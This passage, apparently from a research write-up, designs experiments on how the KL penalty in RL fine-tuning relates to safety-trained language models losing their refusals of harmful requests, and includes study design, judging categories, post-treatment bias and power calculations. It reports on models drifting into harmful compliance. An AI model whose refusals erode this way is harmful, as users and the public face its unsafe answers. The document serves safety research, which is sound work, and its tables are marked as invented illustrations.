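| No reset | Refusal loss levels off when drift does | Refusal loss levels off when task success does | Refusal loss levels off when tool use does |
| Reset | More refusal loss, in line with the added drift | More refusal loss if the reward favours compliance, none if it is neutral, and a gain if it favours refusing | More refusal loss with tools available, little in plain conversation |
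| Optimiser restart | Same as no reset | Same as no reset | Same as no reset |
| Return | Refusals recover as drift falls | Refusals recover as the policy unlearns the task, if the reward had favoured compliance | Refusals with tools recover as the habit of calling them first weakens |

If restarting the optimiser changes refusals while drift and task success stay the same, none of the three explanations accounts for the change. The optimisation itself would be the more likely cause, and the experimenter could not attribute the effect of a hard reset to the reference model.

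If the arms are run on a single task whose reward favours compliance, the distance and direction explanations predict the same pattern, because the reset arm both drifts further and learns more. Running the arms on tasks with different rewards can distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier example of prompts that combine a trivia question with a mildly harmful request, the starting policy refuses the harmful part 20% of the time. After three rounds at β = 1, the refusal rate would be 4.2% if refusals never succeed, 20% if refusing is independent of success, and 83.4% if only refusals succeed, although the drift would be 0.930 nats in all three cases.

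The experimenter can test whether the path matters by adding a run with a fixed reference at β = 1/3. This run has the same optimum as three rounds at β = 1, so its task success and drift should match the reset arm's. If its refusal rate differs, total task drift cannot fully explain the loss of refusals. The test would repeat the comparison by Ackermann and colleagues, measuring refusals instead of gold reward.

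The no-reset and return arms allow a similar comparison. If both reach their optimum, they finish with the same reference, coefficient, task success and task drift, but by different routes. The distance explanation predicts equal refusal rates. But the penalty acts only on the training prompts, so restoring the original reference may restore the policy's old answers to trivia questions but not its refusals of harmful requests. If refusals did not recover and refusal-context drift stayed high in the return arm, refusal loss could still follow distance measured on harmful requests, even though task drift had failed to predict it.

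Task drift and task success in the return arm may not fall all the way to the no-reset level, because the policy rarely samples responses that it has almost stopped producing. The experimenter should therefore confirm that both have reached that level before drawing any conclusion from the refusals.

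## Running the sweep and reading the result

No published study appears to have varied the KL coefficient under a pure task reward and then counted refusals, although a company may have done so internally. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this design. Cho and colleagues measured harmful responses before and after RL on mathematics and code, but used a single coefficient for each model size. Yang and colleagues measured refusals in search agents, but used a coefficient of 0.001 in all their main runs. *Safety Instincts* varied the coefficient and measured safety, but its reward favoured refusals. Kaczér and colleagues varied the coefficient in RL on school mathematics, but tested only mathematics. A laboratory that can train a small model with GRPO could run the missing experiment with existing methods.

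### Setting up the runs

The starting model should refuse most harmful requests, so that a loss of refusals can be measured. The 7-billion-parameter instruct branch of Olmo 3 is a reasonable choice because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. Latif and colleagues found that the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

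It would be useful to add a second starting model, because the relation between drift and refusal in one model may not apply to another that learned to refuse differently. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained some models for safety with ordinary GRPO and others with a variant that puts extra weight on the lowest-scoring responses. They then fine-tuned both kinds of Mistral model on harmless data under 48 combinations of settings. Safety fell as the models drifted, but the models trained with the variant stayed safer across the range.

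The task needs checkable answers and training prompts that contain no harmful requests. The reward should be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for formatting or for using a tool. If the model can't produce the required answer format, the experimenter can first train it to do so with supervised fine-tuning, and use the fine-tuned model as the starting policy. The starting policy should already solve perhaps a fifth of the tasks, because otherwise training with a strong KL penalty may never produce a model that can solve them.

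One possible design has 44 runs:

| Part | Task | What varies | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sweep | Trivia with a search tool | β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with four seeds each | 24 |
| Second way to change drift | Trivia with a search tool | Learning rate at a third and three times the usual value, with β at 0.01 and four seeds each | 8 |
| Second reward | Mathematics without tools | β at 0, 0.1 and 1, with four seeds each | 12 |

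The values of the KL coefficient β are roughly evenly spaced on a log scale, with 0.3 added because the optimal policy changes most between 0.1 and 1. For a search agent that starts with a 20% success rate, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 has a success rate of 88% and a drift of 1.06 nats from the starting model. Everything else in the objective stays fixed, including the penalty estimator, whose gradient the experimenter has checked. Each run has a seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the questions.

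Each run should save checkpoints early and often, for example after 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 updates, because refusals can drop quickly and then level off. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 gave no harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 67.0%, and 5,000 examples raised it only to 67.9%. That was supervised training, but a sweep with the same pattern and no early checkpoints would produce a flat line, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that drift has no effect.

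Learning rate is a convenient second way to change drift, but it has side effects. When Sabbaghi and colleagues raised it tenfold in supervised fine-tuning, drift rose slightly and safety fell slightly, but ordinary answers became much less helpful. A modest range of learning rates is therefore safer. Training duration is a third way, and the saved checkpoints already cover a range of durations. Reference resets are a fourth.

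### What to record

At every checkpoint, the experimenter measures the success rate on new task questions, task drift, and refusal-context drift on a probe set. The model also responds to a separate set of harmful requests, once in plain conversation and once with tools, and to harmless requests that sound harmful. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests fall together, the model has probably become more compliant in general. In the tool format, it helps to record how often the model opens with a tool call and to judge each query separately from the final reply. When Yang and colleagues made their trained agents search before they could refuse, refusal scores fell by up to 23.8%, but the queries' harmlessness scores fell by up to 69.6%.

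A refusal rate alone can't distinguish a model that has become dangerous from one that has broken. Suppose that the starting model refuses 92% of harmful requests, complies with 6% and gives unusable responses to 2%. Two trained models each refuse 80%:

| Model | Refuses | Complies harmfully | Gives an unusable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Trained model A | 80% | 18% | 2% |
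| Trained model B | 80% | 7% | 13% |

Both models' refusal rates fell by 12 percentage points, but model A's lost refusals became harmful compliance, while most of model B's became incoherent responses. A judge should therefore classify every response as a refusal, harmful compliance, incoherent, or a harmless reply that neither refuses nor complies, such as a change of subject.

Counting only harmful responses leads to the opposite mistake. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-TAR, a model already trained to resist tampering, on school mathematics. Its harmfulness score fell, but only because its general ability had collapsed.

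Missing answers also need their own category, since a reasoning model may reach its length limit before it answers. Latif and colleagues report the share of responses that contain a final answer, so that a blank doesn't count as a refusal. When they switched on thinking mode in the smallest Qwen3 model, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 5.7 percentage points. Among requests that the model answered in both modes, it rose by 6.2 points. The gap between these two figures is small, but it could be much larger if RL makes responses longer.

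The severity of unsafe responses should also be kept separate from the refusal rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL to make models more helpful on complex requests, and responses grew longer. They report that unsafe responses also became more detailed, so a harmfulness score can rise even if the model refuses as often as before.

A change of format can also cause judging errors. Yang and colleagues compared their judge model with two human raters on 100 requests, and its refusal scores were within one point of the humans' on a five-point scale 92% of the time. However, when an agent found nothing useful and searched again with a refined query, the judge often wrongly scored this as a refusal. If RL teaches agents to search more persistently, this error will become more common during training and hide some of the refusal loss. Someone who doesn't know which run produced each response should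 therefore read a sample of responses from every coefficient.

The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as a collapsed run, for example one whose model gives coherent answers to fewer than 95% of ordinary requests. It is better to report the results with and without these runs than to drop them silently.

### Equal steps, equal reward and equal drift

The same runs allow three comparisons. The following invented results include two checkpoints from one run and one from another:

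| β | Updates | Task success | Task drift (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 80% | 4.0 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 300 | 60% | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 1.2 | 88% |

After 1,000 updates each, the run with the weaker penalty has a refusal rate 6 points lower than the run with the stronger penalty. Because the experimenter set β and kept everything else the same, a consistent difference across seeds must be an effect of β. But the weaker penalty also let the model learn more, so we can't tell whether the additional learning or the additional drift reduced refusals.

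At equal reward (60% success), the two runs refuse equally often, although one has drifted 2.0 nats and the other 1.2. This counts against distance as the explanation and suggests that refusals fall as the model learns the task. If the run with more drift had lost more refusals, distance would look more plausible. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly compared forgetting in supervised and RL models that performed equally well on the new task. Sabbaghi and colleagues also checked that their safer models hadn't simply learned less. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the Mistral models solved 55.5% of problems with ordinary GRPO and 56.2% with the safer variant.

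**Equal drift.** The third comparison holds distance fixed and varies something else, ideally the reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues provide a precedent, although their reward scored safety and helpfulness instead of success at a task. They wanted to compare the best policies each algorithm could find within a similar distance. During safety training, they therefore tuned β separately for each algorithm and setting so that every model ended with a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats per token from the reference. The models reached similar safety scores but lost safety at different rates during later fine-tuning. In a further test, they used RL to increase helpfulness and again tuned β to keep the models at roughly the same distance from their base policy, but the models still differed in safety.

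Two models with the same average KL per token can still differ completely in the few opening tokens that often decide a refusal, so the experimenter should also check the match on those tokens.

Tuning β to reach a target drift is better than searching finished runs for checkpoints that happen to match, because some of those matches will be due to chance measurement error. The experimenter can find suitable coefficients in a few pilot runs, then train new seeds with them and analyse only the new runs.

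Comparisons between rewards are the most informative, and existing results show that the differences can be large. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of Olmo 3 that its developers had trained by RL without a supervised stage first. The rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after mathematics, 55.7% after general tasks and 20.2% after a mixture. These models had no refusal training to lose. Their drift is also unknown, so the differences could reflect how far each model moved as well as the direction it moved in. Repeating the comparison from a refusal-trained starting model, at equal drift, would separate the two effects.

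### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Distance from the start | Direction of the reward | Tool-calling habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β, equal steps | More refusal loss, as far as drift increases | More loss if the reward favours compliance, none if it is neutral, and a gain if it favours refusing | More loss with tools, as far as the habit grows |
| Equal reward on one task, different drift | More loss in the run that drifted further | About equal loss | About equal loss if the runs open with tool calls equally often |
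| Equal drift, different rewards | Equal loss | Different loss, possibly with opposite signs | More loss after training that rewards tool use |
| Conversation and tools | Loss in both, if the model has drifted in both | Loss in both, if compliance generalises | Loss mainly with tools |
| Changes in β, learning rate and duration | One curve of refusal against drift for all tasks | One curve of refusal against success for each task | One curve of refusal against the rate of opening with a tool call |

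The explanations can also be true together. A search task might make the model generally more compliant and also teach it to search first. Refusals would then fall in conversation and fall further with tools. The mathematics runs help separate these effects because they can't teach a search habit. If they drift as far as the trivia runs without losing refusals, and the trivia runs lose refusals only with tools, the search habit is the best explanation.

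### Testing for a single curve

The main test of the drift hypothesis is whether all the checkpoints fall on one curve when refusal is plotted against task drift. A strongly penalised model late in training may have drifted as far as a weakly penalised one early in training. If only distance matters, the two should refuse equally often, apart from random variation between runs, and so should a model that drifted equally far because of a higher learning rate.

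To test whether refusal loss follows drift, the experimenter can fit a curve to the main sweep and use it to predict refusal rates in the learning-rate runs. The hypothesis passes if the errors are about as large as the differences between seeds. It fails if they are consistently larger, or if the learning-rate runs all lie on one side of the curve. Each test should leave out whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other and would be too easy to predict from their neighbours.

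As with the forgetting curves, this test only works where the different methods of changing drift produce similar amounts of drift, so an early pilot should check that their ranges overlap.

Sabbaghi and colleagues come closest to such a plot for safety. They tried 48 fine-tuning settings, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the dataset, and whether training updated all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Most settings produced between 0.02 and 0.3 nats of drift per token, and safety scores declined across that range. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed. They do not report how tightly the points fit a curve, so it is unclear how much the choice of setting mattered at a given level of drift. The training was also supervised, and they measured an average safety score instead of counting refusals.

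Refusal loss would probably follow drift on harmful requests more closely than it would follow task drift, but that fit would be less informative. A model cannot refuse far fewer of these requests without drifting on them, so part of the fit is guaranteed. Drift on harmful requests is still useful for detecting changes in how a model refuses, but task drift is the real test, because a model can drift far on trivia and lose no refusals.

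### Why a falling curve is not proof

Even a smooth decline in refusals with drift wouldn't establish that drift causes the loss. One reason is that the coefficient changes what the model learns. The KL sweep in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, which used supervised training, illustrates the problem:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
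| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

Misalignment falls steadily as the KL penalty grows, but so does accuracy. Limited drift and limited learning explain these results, taken alone, equally well. The penalty on one internal direction, described earlier, removed most of the misalignment without reducing accuracy, so the improvement did not require a loss of accuracy.

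The coefficient also affects stability and exploration. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed RL from a model's best checkpoint, where further training had begun to do harm. Validation performance fell immediately without a KL penalty, while with β = 0.1 it improved briefly before training became unstable. The paper attributes the decline to the policy concentrating on a few ways of reasoning and discarding others that would generalise. If the runs in a refusal sweep differ in stability or exploration, their refusal rates may differ for reasons unrelated to total drift.

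Adjusting for drift statistically, by comparing only runs that drifted equally far, can create spurious differences because drift is a result of training. Suppose that half of all runs happen to learn to answer every request directly. This habit adds 1 nat of task drift and lowers the refusal rate by 10 points. A weak penalty also adds 1 nat of drift compared with a strong one, but neither the penalty nor drift itself affects refusals.

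| Penalty | Habit | Task drift (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No | 2 | 92% |
| Strong | Yes | 3 | 82% |
| Weak | No | 3 | 92% |
| Weak | Yes | 4 | 82% |

If we plot these runs together, the average refusal rate falls steadily from 92% at 2 nats to 87% at 3 and 82% at 4, although drift causes none of the loss. Among the runs at 3 nats, the refusal rate is 10 points lower under the strong penalty. The penalty has no effect on refusals, but a strongly penalised run can reach 3 nats only by learning the habit. Statisticians call this error post-treatment bias. Comparing the two penalties without adjusting for drift correctly shows no effect, since both average 87%.

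The equal-reward comparison has the same weakness, because task success is also a result of training. The experimenter should start from the quantities they set and treat matched checkpoints as supporting evidence.

A better test changes drift in two ways, by lowering β and by raising the learning rate, and divides the average change in refusals by the average change in drift for each. For example, if lowering β adds 2 nats of drift and removes 6 points of refusals, the ratio is 3 points per nat. If raising the learning rate also adds 2 nats but removes only 1 point, the ratio is half a point per nat. If both methods cover the same range of drift and the gap between their ratios exceeds the variation between runs, drift can't be the only cause of refusal loss. Similar ratios are weaker evidence than different ones, because a lower β and a higher learning rate may both speed up learning of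 the task. The ratios could then match even if learning the task, rather than drift, caused the loss. The second reward helps to rule this out, since its effect on refusals may differ even when task success rises by the same amount.

Adding a separate penalty on chosen prompts is a more direct intervention. Chen and colleagues applied one only to benign requests during safety training. In a refusal experiment, a similar penalty on trivia questions unrelated to the task could reduce drift on those questions while leaving the task reward unchanged. If the model also refused harmful requests more often at the same level of task success, drift in general would look more like a cause of refusal loss.

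### How many runs are enough

It is easy to collect thousands of responses and still have too little evidence. Yang and colleagues used 871 harmful requests in their main evaluation. Suppose that a model refuses 92% of a set this large before a change in β, and another model refuses 87% after it. The standard error of the difference, treating the two sets of responses as independent, is

√( 0.92 × 0.08 / 871 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 871 ) ≈ 0.0146,

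or about 1.5 percentage points. The 5-point fall is therefore about 3.4 standard errors, which chance in the choice of requests would rarely produce. Since both models respond to the same requests, a paired analysis is often sharper. If 8% of the requests change from refusal to compliance and 3% change the other way, the fall is 4.5 standard errors.

This calculation requires a yes-or-no judgement for each request. Yang and colleagues instead report average scores on a five-point scale, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 92 does not mean that the agent refused 92% of requests.

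More importantly, the calculation shows only that these two models differ, not that β caused the difference. Two runs with the same β would also differ somewhat. For a claim about β, the independent unit is the training run. With one seed per coefficient, you can't measure how much runs vary by chance, however many requests each model receives.

Pooling responses across runs can hide how much the runs differ, as the results from Cho and colleagues show. Their confidence interval for the change in harmful responses, a fall of 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points, pools the responses from six RL runs. The changes in the separate runs, calculated from their published rates, were −20.4, −8.8, +0.6, +2.3, +2.6 and +4.0 points. If we treat the run as the unit, the interval extends from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 7. For the three runs that started from instruct models, the average is a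 rise of 2.3 points, with an interval from a fall of 2 to a rise of 7. The data are compatible with RL making such models slightly safer or noticeably more harmful.

Yang and colleagues trained 16 configurations, covering different models, algorithms and search systems, with one seed each. They argue that consistent results across configurations serve as replication. That is a fair argument for the general claim that RL weakens safety in search agents, but comparing neighbouring KL coefficients requires knowing how much runs with identical settings vary. They also note that their models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a test would give the same responses. This removes noise from sampling responses but not from training.

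In the *Subliminal Learning* sweep, the standard deviations of the misalignment rates ranged from 1.1 to 5.2 points. If refusal rates vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a 5-point fall is only 1.2 standard errors. Testing 10,000 requests instead of 871 would barely change this. An experimenter comparing two coefficients would need about seven runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level.

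Fitting a single trend to all the runs in a sweep is more efficient than comparing neighbouring coefficients separately. If the 24 runs in the main sweep fall into six evenly spaced levels of drift, and refusals decline linearly by 5 points from the first level to the last, then with the same variation of 3 points the decline is 2.8 standard errors. The experimenter would detect it about three times in four. Putting all 24 runs at the two extremes would raise this to 4.1 standard errors but would not show the shape of the curve. Since refusals could drop sharply, the intermediate coefficients are worth the loss of precision. Any money left over is better spent on more seeds than on more requests.
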